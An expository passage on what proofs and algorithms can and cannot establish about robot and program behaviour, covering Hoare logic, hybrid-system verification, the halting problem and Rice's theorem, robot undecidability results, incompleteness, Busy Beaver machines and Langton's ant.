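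Turing's proof about provability used the fact that each state in a machine's run can be derived. From this he showed that if a machine M prints a 0 at some stage, then Un(M), the formula meaning that it does, is provable. The proof derives the run up to that stage and concludes that such a stage exists. In the same way, a proof can refute any false claim that something never happens in a run with known inputs.

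To describe a system fully, one may have to state facts that seem obvious, and Turing himself left one out at first. His formula for a line of the machine's table included the clause that every square except the scanned one keeps its symbol. To apply the clause to a particular square, one has to prove that it isn't the scanned square. In a later correction to *On Computable Numbers*, Turing admitted that this was not always possible. His premises stated that u′ comes next after u, and u″ next after u′, but they did not rule out that u″ also comes directly after u. He thanked Paul Bernays for pointing out the errors and repaired this one by adding a relation to the premises. The omission is easy to miss because anyone who pictures a tape assumes that its squares are distinct. Line (D) in the cleaning robot example is similarly obvious, but without it the premises would not entail that the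 robot isn't turning at step 3.

Every act of a fully described digital machine with known inputs can be derived, so Gödel's theorem cannot be why an engineer fails to explain a particular swerve. However, the inputs are often known only afterwards. The cleaning robot has eight possible combinations of readings at steps 0, 1 and 2. Before the run, its maker can derive that it will drive at step 3 in five of them and turn in the other three, but the description doesn't determine which combination will occur.

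### Proofs that cover every run

Makers usually want to know about all possible runs, and writing them out one at a time is hopeless. As Apt and Olderog recount, Turing suggested in 1949 that a programmer should attach assertions to a program which someone else could check one by one. Robert Floyd made the method fully formal for flowcharts, and in 1969 Tony Hoare extended it to programs written as text. Hoare's logic works with triples,

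{P} S {Q},

which mean that if P is true before program S starts, Q will be true when S finishes.

Hoare's own example divides x by y using subtraction alone, with whole numbers from 0 upwards:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q).

With x = 17 and y = 5, the value of r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. The proof depends on a loop invariant, an assertion that remains true after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y·(1 + q) = r + y·q. When the loop ends, y is greater than r, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs and any number of passes.

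The triple describes only what is true if the program finishes. When y is 0, the program subtracts 0 for ever, and the triple is still true because there is no final result to contradict it. Proving that the loop ends requires a separate argument, such as finding a quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot do so indefinitely. Turing had also put forward this idea in 1949.

Hoare's rules are incomplete on their own, for a reason Apt and Olderog call obvious. The rules cannot prove, for example, that x is not equal to 1 after the assignment x := 0. The assignment rule reduces this to the claim that 0 ≠ 1, which no rule about programs proves. One could add axioms of arithmetic, but no set of axioms that a program can list will yield all the arithmetical truths that proofs about programs may need.

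Stephen Cook's solution, published in 1978, was to separate the two difficulties. He asked what the program rules could prove if every truth about the data were available as a premise. *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models* (2017) states the resulting property, relative completeness, in terms of a structure M, such as the ordinary numbers, and the set Th(M) of all first-order sentences true in M:

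if {P} S {Q} is true in M, then Th(M) ⊢ {P} S {Q}.

Cook proved this for programs built from assignments, sequences, conditionals and while-loops, with one further condition. For every assertion P and program S, the assertion language must be able to describe the set of states that S can reach from states satisfying P. Otherwise, a proof may need an intermediate assertion that the language cannot express. The language of arithmetic, interpreted over the natural numbers, meets this condition.

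Loops are the hard part of the proof because someone has to find an invariant. Edmund Clarke's version of the argument supplies one for every loop, namely the assertion that describes exactly those states from which the loop, if it finishes, finishes with the desired result Q true. Another pass through the loop cannot lead out of this set of states, and if the loop stops immediately, Q must already be true. The invariant therefore always exists, but it may not help, since it essentially restates the desired result. Checking that the starting states belong to the set can be as hard as the original problem.

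*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) explains relative completeness as a guarantee that proving things about programs is "no harder" than proving things about the underlying data. When the data are whole numbers, no algorithm can prove everything about them, because the truths of arithmetic include, in coded form, all the truths about which programs eventually stop. No maker has access to all of these truths. Cook's theorem still helps makers locate the problem when they can't prove a true claim about a program. They may need a better invariant or a stronger background theory, but they don't need a new rule for loops or assignments.

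### Programs that move

A robot's program issues commands at separate moments, but the robot moves continuously in between. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) presents differential dynamic logic, a logic for proofs about hybrid systems. Its programs may contain differential equations. If α is such a program, [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The program α* repeats α any finite number of times. The formula [α*]φ therefore expresses a never claim, because it requires φ to hold after every number of repetitions.

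One of Platzer's examples is a car at position x, with speed v, approaching a stoplight at position m. It can brake with deceleration b. One might expect that a car which is short of the light and already braking will never pass it. The attempt to prove this shows what is missing. The rules replace the differential equations of motion by their solution, which leaves the requirement

for every t ≥ 0, x + vt − (b/2)t² ≤ m.

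An algorithm for the arithmetic of real numbers then eliminates t and returns v² ≤ 2b(m − x). This means braking is enough only if the car's stopping distance, v²/(2b), is no greater than the distance to the light, m − x.

A controller may also accelerate, at a rate A, and may have to wait up to ε seconds before its next decision. It can safely do so if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

(The survey prints x − m here, evidently a slip.) For a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second, with b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.5, the stopping distance is 1 metre, but the controller may accelerate only if the light is at least 2.69 metres away. With this test, v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is a loop invariant, so whichever choice the controller makes, the vehicle will still have room to stop when the controller next decides. The proof shows that the modelled vehicle never passes the light, however long it runs.

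Platzer shows that no sound proof system for the logic can be complete, because hybrid programs can express facts about whole numbers. A loop that adds 1 to a variable can define the whole numbers, and so can smooth motion, since the zeros of a sine wave are evenly spaced. He therefore proved completeness relative to a set of assumed truths, as Cook did. Cook assumed all truths about the data. In a hybrid system the data are real numbers, and an algorithm can already decide their first-order arithmetic, so the difficulty must come from the motion. Platzer instead assumes the valid formulas about differential equations and proves that every valid formula of the logic can be derived from them.

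Platzer later proved a counterpart in which the supplied truths concern only programs with discrete steps. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states both theorems, which together imply that, for provability, continuous motion adds no difficulty that step-by-step computation doesn't already have. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) extends the result to hybrid systems that run in parallel and exchange messages, which are closer to a group of delivery robots sharing a pavement. In all these cases the maker still needs a source for the supplied truths.

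For one important class of claims, proofs do not need an unlimited supply of truths. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) consider claims that a system can reach a certain kind of state, and require them to be robust, so that tiny changes in the values do not make a true claim false. "The robot gets within 10 centimetres of the dock" can be robust, but "the robot stops exactly at the dock" is not, because the slightest change in where it stops would make the claim false. They prove that every valid robust reachability claim has a derivation, even if the system needs an unbounded amount of time to reach the state. Robustness leaves a margin for error, so a proof can replace the continuous motion with many short straight steps and show that the accumulated error stays inside the margin.

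The result does not carry over to claims about what always happens. Abou El Wafa and Platzer permit such claims only where there are no loops and the motion stays within fixed bounds. The formula [x := 0; (x := x + 1)*]φ, for example, means that φ is true of every whole number, and a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich implies that no proof system can derive all the true claims of this form. Likewise, if one of Turing's machines prints a 0, or a moving robot robustly reaches a place, a finite proof can establish it, but a true claim that something never or always happens may have no finite proof.

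### A reasoner who has drawn every consequence

Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it believes everything that its beliefs entail. Standard logics of knowledge build in this idealisation by assuming that a reasoner knows every logical truth, and that if it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it also knows ψ. Each assumption is harmless for short, obvious inferences, but together they imply that the reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows, however long the chain of inferences.

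An omniscient reasoner can do more than a very fast computer. A computer can list the consequences of some premises one after another, but at any moment it has produced only finitely many. The omniscient reasoner has the whole infinite list, so it can see when a claim is not on it. Church and Turing's result implies that no program can do this for every claim and every set of premises.

If the cleaning robot's maker were omniscient in this sense, no act that followed from the description and the known inputs would surprise them, including the drive towards the obstacle at step 3. If the future inputs were unknown, the maker would know what the robot would do for each possible sequence of readings, but could still be surprised by which sequence occurred. Omniscience would not help with a false premise, as with the worn gripper, or with a wish that nobody had written down, as with Dot at the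 police cordon.

Even an omniscient maker may be unable to derive that a robot will never do something, although it is true. Suppose the description is correct and the robot will never enter a certain room, but the maker's first-order premises do not entail this. For any given inputs, the maker can derive that the robot is outside the room at step 1, at step 2, and at every later step. The general claim may still not follow, because the premises may also be true in a non-standard structure where the robot enters the room at a "step" beyond all the ordinary numbers. The maker would then have no guarantee that the robot will stay out, but could not be surprised by seeing it enter, because the maker would already have derived any entry at an ordinary step from the inputs.

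## What no proof system can settle about every robot

A robot may never enter a certain room even though its maker's premises don't entail that it never will. Better axioms may close this gap for any single robot, but no list of axioms that a program can generate closes it for all robots. The reason comes from the simpler question of whether an ordinary program ever stops.

### A program that does the opposite

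A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The term applies only to classes, because for a single question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

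*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives a short proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose someone offers us a program H that solves it. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program, as it does whenever a compiler translates source code. We can therefore write a program D that takes any program B as input and proceeds as follows:

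1. D runs H to find out whether B halts on its own text.
2. If H answers "yes", D enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers "no", D stops.

Now we run D on its own text. If H outputs that D halts, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D doesn't halt, D halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what H was supposed to do, however long we let it run.

The same construction also works if H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Either answer about D would be wrong, so H must run forever without answering, and D never gets past its first step. D therefore doesn't halt on its own text, which we know but H can never report.

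### Why robots need a different proof

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to almost everything a program does. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Giving the output "X" for some input is a semantic property, but having fewer than a thousand lines is not, because it depends on how the program is written. According to the theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to the question of whether an agent ever takes an action outside a permitted set.

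To prove the theorem, suppose that some program Q has a given property and that a program which runs for ever without output lacks it. For any machine M and input i, we can write a new program that simulates M on i, discards the result, and then runs Q. If M halts on i, the new program gives the same outputs as Q, so it has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program produces no output, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that recognised the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program without output has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

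Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann explain why Rice's theorem doesn't directly show that the safety of robots is undecidable, even with "obeys the traffic rules" as the property. The new program in Rice's proof does nothing until its simulation ends, which may never happen. A robot's program can't wait like that, because each of its cycles must end in finite time. Rice's theorem is also about programs that read an input, compute and ideally stop, whereas the control software of a moving robot is meant to keep running.

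*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* gets round this by asking whether a program ever executes a given instruction. Some software contains instructions that run only on a certain date, as the Michelangelo virus did, or after a particular sequence of inputs. No algorithm can tell for every program whether a given instruction ever runs, even if we know that the program always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. The time limit doesn't help because the question covers all inputs. A program can simulate M for as many steps as its input is long, and execute the suspect instruction only if M has halted by then. Every run stays within the time limit, but if M ever halts, a long enough input will trigger the instruction.

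### A robot with a second job

That result covers many separate runs of a program, but a robot has one run that goes on indefinitely. The first theorem of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann covers this case for properties of a robot's actions that are "non-trivial" in a special sense. A property P is non-trivial if there is a robot program ρ whose actions always satisfy P, and an engineer could replace those actions between two cycles, while the robot is running, with others that violate P in some situations that have a non-zero probability of arising. The robot must carry on without interruption after the replacement. It keeps its sensors, its memory and its way of assessing a situation, and only its responses change.

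For example, let ρ control a delivery robot that stops whenever the light is red, and let the alternative action be to drive on. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial P, no algorithm can tell, for every robot with potentially unlimited memory, whether its actions always satisfy P. This holds even if the observer can read the robot's program and watch the robot for any finite time.

For the proof, number all Turing machines and let Mₓ be machine number x, running on the number x as its input. For each x, there is a robot program τₓ that works like ρ but has a second job:

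- At the start, it sets a variable b to "true" and stores the starting configuration of Mₓ.
- In every cycle, it senses and assesses its surroundings as ρ does.
- While b is true, it acts like ρ and then simulates the next 100 steps of Mₓ. If Mₓ halts during these steps, it sets b to "false".
- Once b is false, it takes the alternative actions.

The limit of 100 steps ensures that every cycle ends, so τₓ is a valid robot program. If Mₓ never halts, the robot stops at every red light for ever. If Mₓ halts, the robot switches to the alternative actions, and from then on there are situations in which it drives on at red. In short,

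τₓ always satisfies P if and only if Mₓ never halts.

An algorithm that could decide for every robot whether it always satisfies P could therefore also decide, for every x, whether machine x halts on the number x. The proof about D rules out even this special case, because it used only programs that run on their own text. So no algorithm can decide for every robot whether it always satisfies P.

How long the robot's good conduct lasts depends on the machine it simulates. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives figures for small machines that start on a blank tape and run for a long time before halting. One with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. A robot that completes ten cycles a second would finish simulating it in about 55 days and then change its conduct. A machine with six states runs for more than 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴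 steps. A robot simulating that one would fail the theorem's standard, although it would not drive through a red light in anyone's lifetime.

The program τₓ has no hidden parts. The maker can read in it that the robot's behaviour changes if Mₓ halts, and can derive what the robot does at any given step after given inputs. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether the change will ever happen.

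A year later, the same two computer scientists used simpler assumptions in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022). Much as Rice did, they call a property non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others don't. Their proof uses idle robots, which take no outward action but can still compute. If an idle robot obeys the rule being checked, such as "never drive on at red", they take a robot that breaks the rule and keep it idle unless the machine it simulates halts. If an idle robot breaks the rule, such as "never stop making deliveries for good", they take a robot that obeys it and make it idle if the simulated machine halts. Either way, the combined robot obeys the rule exactly if the machine never halts.

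This version also requires the property to be "regular". A course of events that violates the rule must still violate it when preceded by any finite period of idling, and if idling for ever violates the rule, it must still do so after any finite period of activity. "Don't turn left in the first ten steps" is not regular, since a robot that turns left at step 3 would comply if it idled for ten steps beforehand. Undecidability affects rules with no time limit, whereas a maker can settle this one by checking every possible sequence of readings for the first ten steps.

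### From algorithms to proofs

These limits on algorithms also limit proofs, because a program can search for proofs. Suppose the maker has a theory T that proves only true claims and whose axioms a program can list. Suppose also that, for every x, T proves either that τₓ always stops at red lights or that it doesn't. We could then find out whether Mₓ halts by searching the derivations from T until one ended in either claim. The search would always succeed, and the answer would be correct because T proves only true claims. But no algorithm can determine for every x whether Mₓ halts, so T proves neither claim about at least one robot τₓ.

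Such a robot does stop at every red light, although T can't prove it. If Mₓ halted, a theory with enough arithmetic to follow a finite computation could prove that by writing out the run, and could then derive that the robot doesn't always stop at red. T doesn't prove this, so Mₓ never halts, which means the robot always stops at red.

This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In its general form, the theorem is that any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic and axioms that a program can list leaves some sentence of its language neither proved nor refuted. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add a result that leads to the same conclusion about robots. If a rule is regular and non-trivial, no program can list exactly the robots that obey it. A program can list everything that a theory proves, so there must be some robots that obey the rule but that a sound theory cannot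 prove obey it.

This argument shows that such a robot exists without identifying it. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that provides a specific example. It searches for a proof in T that it never stops, and stops if it finds one. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) The corresponding robot searches for a proof in T that it always stops at red lights. It stops at red lights until it finds one, then drives through them. If T contained such a proof, the robot would eventually find it and make its conclusion false. If T is sound, it therefore contains no such proof, and the robot always stops at red lights.

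We can know this even though T can't prove it because we assumed that T is sound. For bbchallenge's machine, it is enough to assume that T is consistent. The machine stops only if T proves that it doesn't. But if it stopped, T could also prove that it stops, by writing out the run, so T would be inconsistent. We can carry out this reasoning within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, the machine never stops". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that the machine never stops, which a consistent T can't do. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

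### Waiting for a contradiction in mathematics

The second theorem lets us construct a robot whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). Yedidia and Aaronson describe a machine Z that derives the theorems of ZFC one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. Z runs for ever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore can't prove that Z runs for ever. This limit concerns one particular machine, whereas the halting problem is a question about all machines.

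Suppose the delivery robot also simulates Z as its second job. It stops at red lights, derives a few more theorems in each cycle, and will drive on at red only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, its maker's axioms. Most mathematicians are confident that no such contradiction exists, and a maker who agrees will expect the robot always to stop at red. But the maker can't derive from ZFC that it always will.

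Such a machine can be fairly small. Yedidia and Aaronson expected that a direct search for contradictions would need a huge number of states, since the machine would have to handle both the axioms of set theory and the rules of logic. They instead used the logician Harvey Friedman's statement about graphs, which implies that ZFC is consistent. Their machine has 7,910 states, and its full description takes 157,819 bits. Their result assumes that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. It also depends on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

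Direct searches need far fewer states than this. Stefan O'Rear built a machine with 748 states before the end of May 2016, and Andrew Wade got down to 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times within eleven days, twice with the help of ChatGPT. On 21 October it was 215 states, held by a machine of Vladimir Reshetnikov's. Its entry links to a file for the proof checker Rocq. With two symbols, a machine of this size has a table of only 430 lines. Mathematicians have settled the behaviour of all machines with up to five states on a blank tape, so the smallest machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

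A capable system can be predictable. Gödel's and Turing's theorems rule out a method of proof that works for every robot, but they leave open how hard it is to prove something about a particular one. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper on AI alignment, claims to prove from these theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. This is partly true, because a system that can run any program it receives does raise undecidable questions, such as which of those programs it will ever finish running. But other questions about the same system may be easy. If a relay cuts the current to its motors whenever the light is red, we can prove that the motors have no current at red, whatever the system computes.

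### Robots with finite memory

One objection is that real robots have limited memory, whereas the program τₓ may need ever more memory to store the tape of Mₓ. One gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. This number is enormous, but because it is finite, a program with N possible states and no input must either halt or return to an earlier state within N steps. If it returns, it repeats itself for ever. If the program has inputs, an algorithm can list all the states it can reach from the start, cycle by cycle, until no new ones appear. In principle, this settles whether the program can ever reach a state in which it drives on at red.

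Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption in practice, and say their theorem shows what kind of limit an observer may approach. They have a separate argument for robots with bounded memory, in which the robot uses the observer's verdict. In the later paper, they allow a robot to run its simulation on a cloud computer. The robot then doesn't need a large memory on board, but the cloud is also finite, and a complete design description would have to include it.

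Melo and colleagues reply that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which needs a still larger one to check it, and so on without end. But this regress only matters to someone who wants to verify every computer in the series. A maker who wants to know about one delivery robot needs only the first larger computer, though nobody could build it if it had to go through the robot's states one at a time.

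A better reply to the objection is that makers rarely want a proof for exactly one gigabyte. They want to know that the program is safe however much memory the next model has. Suppose τₓ abandons its simulation and continues like ρ if its memory runs out. For any particular amount of memory, its behaviour is decidable. But it always stops at red with every amount of memory exactly if Mₓ never halts, so whether it does so is again undecidable. Proofs about programs often ignore memory limits. Hoare's proof about division by repeated subtraction, for example, covers numbers of any size.

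### Stronger axioms

A maker could also strengthen the axioms. If we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, we can easily prove that the robot simulating Z always stops at red lights. For every robot that obeys a rule, some true axiom lets us prove that it does, even if that axiom is just the claim that this robot obeys the rule. But no single sound theory proves this for every such robot.

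The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so it can't prove that a new robot searching it for contradictions will never find one. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle even with an added axiom asserting the existence of "subtle cardinals", which are extremely large infinite numbers. A program that keeps adding stronger axioms for ever doesn't help either, because a program can generate the whole list of axioms it would ever add, and the incompleteness theorems therefore apply to that list too.

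A maker who cares only about machines up to a certain size could in theory add one axiom that settles which of them halt. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting two-symbol machine with k states takes on a blank tape. If we knew BB(215), we could run any such 215-state machine for that many steps, and if it was still running, it would never halt. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove what BB(215) is, since otherwise it could prove its own consistency in this way. The maker would have to accept a value on other grounds. If that value were too small, the maker might certify a robot that would later drive through a red light.

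Stronger axioms settle more cases, but the maker has to believe them without being able to derive them from the old ones. A proof of the robot's safety that relies on the new axioms is only as trustworthy as they are.

### Building only what one can prove

The most useful response to undecidability is for makers to use only programs about which they can prove what they need. A theorem about all possible programs doesn't rule this out. Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs always meet a given standard. They propose building systems from a finite set of components that provably meet the standard, using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Makers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that designers need methods that make systems correct by construction.

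Melo and colleagues also require that the system always reach a final state after finitely many steps. A feed-forward neural network, in which data pass once through a fixed series of layers, meets this requirement. If its input has L bits, a maker could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output, so the question is decidable, though there are soon too many inputs to check in practice as L grows. For robots, applying the requirement only to single cycles isn't enough. Every cycle of τₓ ends, but the robot's behaviour over all cycles is still undecidable because it keeps the state of its simulation from one cycle to the next. If the robot had to switch itself off permanently after, say, a thousand hours, the maker would have only finitely many cases to check.

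Another of their suggestions, a filter, is more useful for robots that keep running. It submits each proposed output to a "judge function" and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge function approves. If we give τₓ a filter that replaces "drive" with "stop" whenever the light is red, we can prove that the robot never drives on at red without knowing anything about Mₓ. If Mₓ never halts, the filter never changes an output. In some cases we can't prove that the filter will never intervene, but this no longer affects whether the robot obeys the rule.

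Wiedermann and van Leeuwen believe their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to prevent a robot from acting unethically while it runs. For rules like this one, that conclusion seems too strong. Their theorem rules out an algorithm that can tell from any robot's program whether the robot will ever break the rule, but a governor has to judge only the next action.

The filter needs a judge function that returns its result in time, and at least one acceptable action must always be available. If the light changes when the robot is halfway across the road, stopping may be as bad as driving on. The filter would then have to intervene earlier, as the controller of the car approaching a stoplight did, and the maker would need an invariant to prove that it always intervenes early enough. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge function the main difficulty in practice.

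Unlike makers, people who receive software from others often can't choose its design. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* describes a hypothetical case in which a suspected saboteur supplies a new control system for a railway switch, with its full source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. Although the code determines the right decision and the guard has unlimited time, no algorithm makes the right decision for every program she might have written, even if she truthfully promises that her software runs in linear time.

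The guard cannot succeed because it must prevent accidents without ever detaining an engineer whose software is safe. If it only had to prevent accidents, it could detain the engineer until she produced a proof that her software was safe, since checking a proof is routine. But it might then detain an engineer whose software was safe but who couldn't prove it from the accepted axioms. To be released, she could write a simpler program that she could prove safe.

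## Consequences that cost too much to derive

If a digital robot's description is accurate and its inputs are on record, its maker can derive everything it does. But the derivation may take longer than the robot takes to act, or longer than anyone can wait. Sometimes a cleverer method avoids most of the work, but it's hard to know in advance whether one exists. Very small programs are good examples of this because a few lines describe them completely.

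### Langton's ant

In 1986 Christopher Langton, a researcher in artificial life, introduced a simulated ant that walks on an endless grid of black and white cells. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, gives its two rules:

- On a white cell, the ant turns right, makes the cell black and moves forward one cell.
- On a black cell, the ant turns left, makes the cell white and moves forward one cell.

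Suppose the whole grid is white and the ant faces north. It turns right four times, which brings it back to its first cell and leaves a black two-by-two square. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left and leaves the square heading west. The pattern keeps a rotational symmetry for about 500 steps, then becomes a disorderly patch that grows until about step 10,000. At that point the ant suddenly starts to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle moves it two cells along each axis, so it travels away diagonally forever and leaves a regular track called the highway.

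The highway is not written into either rule, which makes the ant a natural candidate for the emergence test. Yet anyone can derive the highway by working through some 10,000 steps, and the same derivation shows that it continues forever. Once the ant has completed a 104-step cycle with only white cells ahead, it faces the same situation two cells further along the diagonal, so the cycle must repeat. We can therefore locate the ant after a billion steps by dividing by 104 instead of simulating every step. It will be about 19 million cells away along each axis. No comparable shortcut is known for the disorderly phase.

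Some facts about the ant can be derived without simulation. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) explains why the ant eventually leaves any finite region, whatever the starting colours. The ant turns at every step, so it moves alternately along rows and columns. It therefore enters half the cells, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, only from the left or right, and the other half only from above or below.

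If the ant stayed in a finite region, it would have to repeat a fixed cycle and visit the same cells again and again, because the region allows only finitely many arrangements of colours and ant, and each arrangement has only one possible predecessor. In the leftmost column the ant visits, it can enter and leave the highest visited cell only through the neighbours to the right and below. If it enters from the right, it must turn left and leave downwards. This visit changes the cell's colour, so at the next visit the ant turns right and leaves upwards, onto a cell it was supposed never to visit. Entering from below leads to the same kind of contradiction.

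The proof shows that the ant gets out, but not how soon. Etse proves that no arrangement of colours occurs twice while the ant is inside a region of d cells, so the ant must leave within 2ᵈ steps. For a 9 by 9 square, this limit is more than 10²⁴ steps. A finer argument gives a limit of (n + 1)! steps for an n by n square, which is 3,628,800 when n is 9. For a strip two cells high and n cells long, the limit is 6(n − 1) steps, and some patterns keep the ant inside for exactly that long.

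Nobody has proved that the ant always ends up on the highway when it starts with finitely many black cells. Gajardo and colleagues tried at least 100 million random starting patterns, and the ant reached the highway every time. But they also ran related ants that use more colours, and one of these built a different highway from its usual one in about three of every million runs that produced a highway. They think Langton's ant might also have behaviours too rare for anyone to have seen. *Sideways on the highways* (2025) describes two related ants that build highways from some finite patterns and do something else from others, so the conjecture can't be true of all such ants.

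*Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, points out that a proof of the conjecture would make every question about a finite starting pattern decidable, because we could run the ant until the highway appears and work out the rest. The proof would not make the answers easy to compute. The paper shows how to arrange coloured cells so that the ant's path computes any logical circuit, so predicting whether the ant will visit a given cell is at least as hard as evaluating the circuit. Most computer scientists doubt that extra processors can speed up that task very much. With infinite starting patterns, the ant can simulate any Turing machine, which makes some questions about its path undecidable.

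### Forty-seven million steps

A Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine of a given size can run, so finding one involves predicting the behaviour of every machine of that size. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, although its table has only ten entries. A year later Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the five-state maximum, BB(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it was, using the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq.

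The machines that halt were easy to handle, because a modern computer can quickly run 47 million steps. It was harder to prove that all the others never halt. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and deals with most of them automatically. Nearly all of its methods look for a set of configurations that includes every one the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Loop invariants in Hoare's logic use the same idea.

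Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually settles into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ disorderly steps. At a trillion steps a second, a simulation would take over 10³² years to reach the loop, so nobody could have found it by running the machine step by step.

Even the winning machine has a shortcut. As *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021) recounts, Pascal Michel showed that it performs a simple calculation on whole numbers. At certain moments the tape represents a number x, which is 0 at the start. What happens next depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3:

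- If the remainder is 0, the next number is (5x + 18)/3.
- If the remainder is 1, the next number is (5x + 22)/3.
- If the remainder is 2, the machine halts.

The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last one leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so fourteen short calculations show that the machine halts. Whether the machine halts on every other starting tape was still unknown in 2021.

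### The six-state problem

A sixth state makes the numbers vastly larger. Blanchard and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run the machine to its end. We know it halts because mathematicians have proved rules that each cover an enormous number of its steps.

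According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines only once. In June 2024, contributors recognised that one machine, now called Antihydra, involves a question like the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that we will always reach 1 if we start with any positive whole number x and keep halving it when it is even and replacing it with 3x + 1 when it is odd.

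Antihydra's rule is

H(x) = 3x/2 if x is even, and H(x) = (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd.

Starting from 8, the sequence runs 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd number. After the first eight numbers it stands at 10. The machine halts if the counter ever falls below 0, which would require more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact formulas for the number of steps between one number and the next, but nobody knows whether the machine halts.

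It almost certainly doesn't. If odd and even numbers came up as randomly as heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per number on average. The probability r that it ever falls one point below its current value would satisfy r = ½ + ½r³, because it either drops at once or rises by two points and then has to fall by three. The solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Blanchard and colleagues raise this to the power 1,073,720,885, the number of points the counter would still have to lose, and get a probability of about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

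But the numbers aren't random, since the rule determines them all. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probability models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does. A maker whose robot contained Antihydra might reasonably be confident of what the robot would do without being able to derive it. The bbchallenge wiki connects the problem to a long-standing open question about the powers of 3/2, so the problem's difficulty isn't peculiar to Turing machines.

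Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that proposes rules of this kind from runs of undecided machines and proves them in the proof checker Lean. It found and proved rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. The rules make the machines much faster to simulate and turn the question of whether they halt into one about whole numbers, but they don't answer it. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), though they are aware of what happened to Brady's prediction.

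### Derivable, but only by simulation

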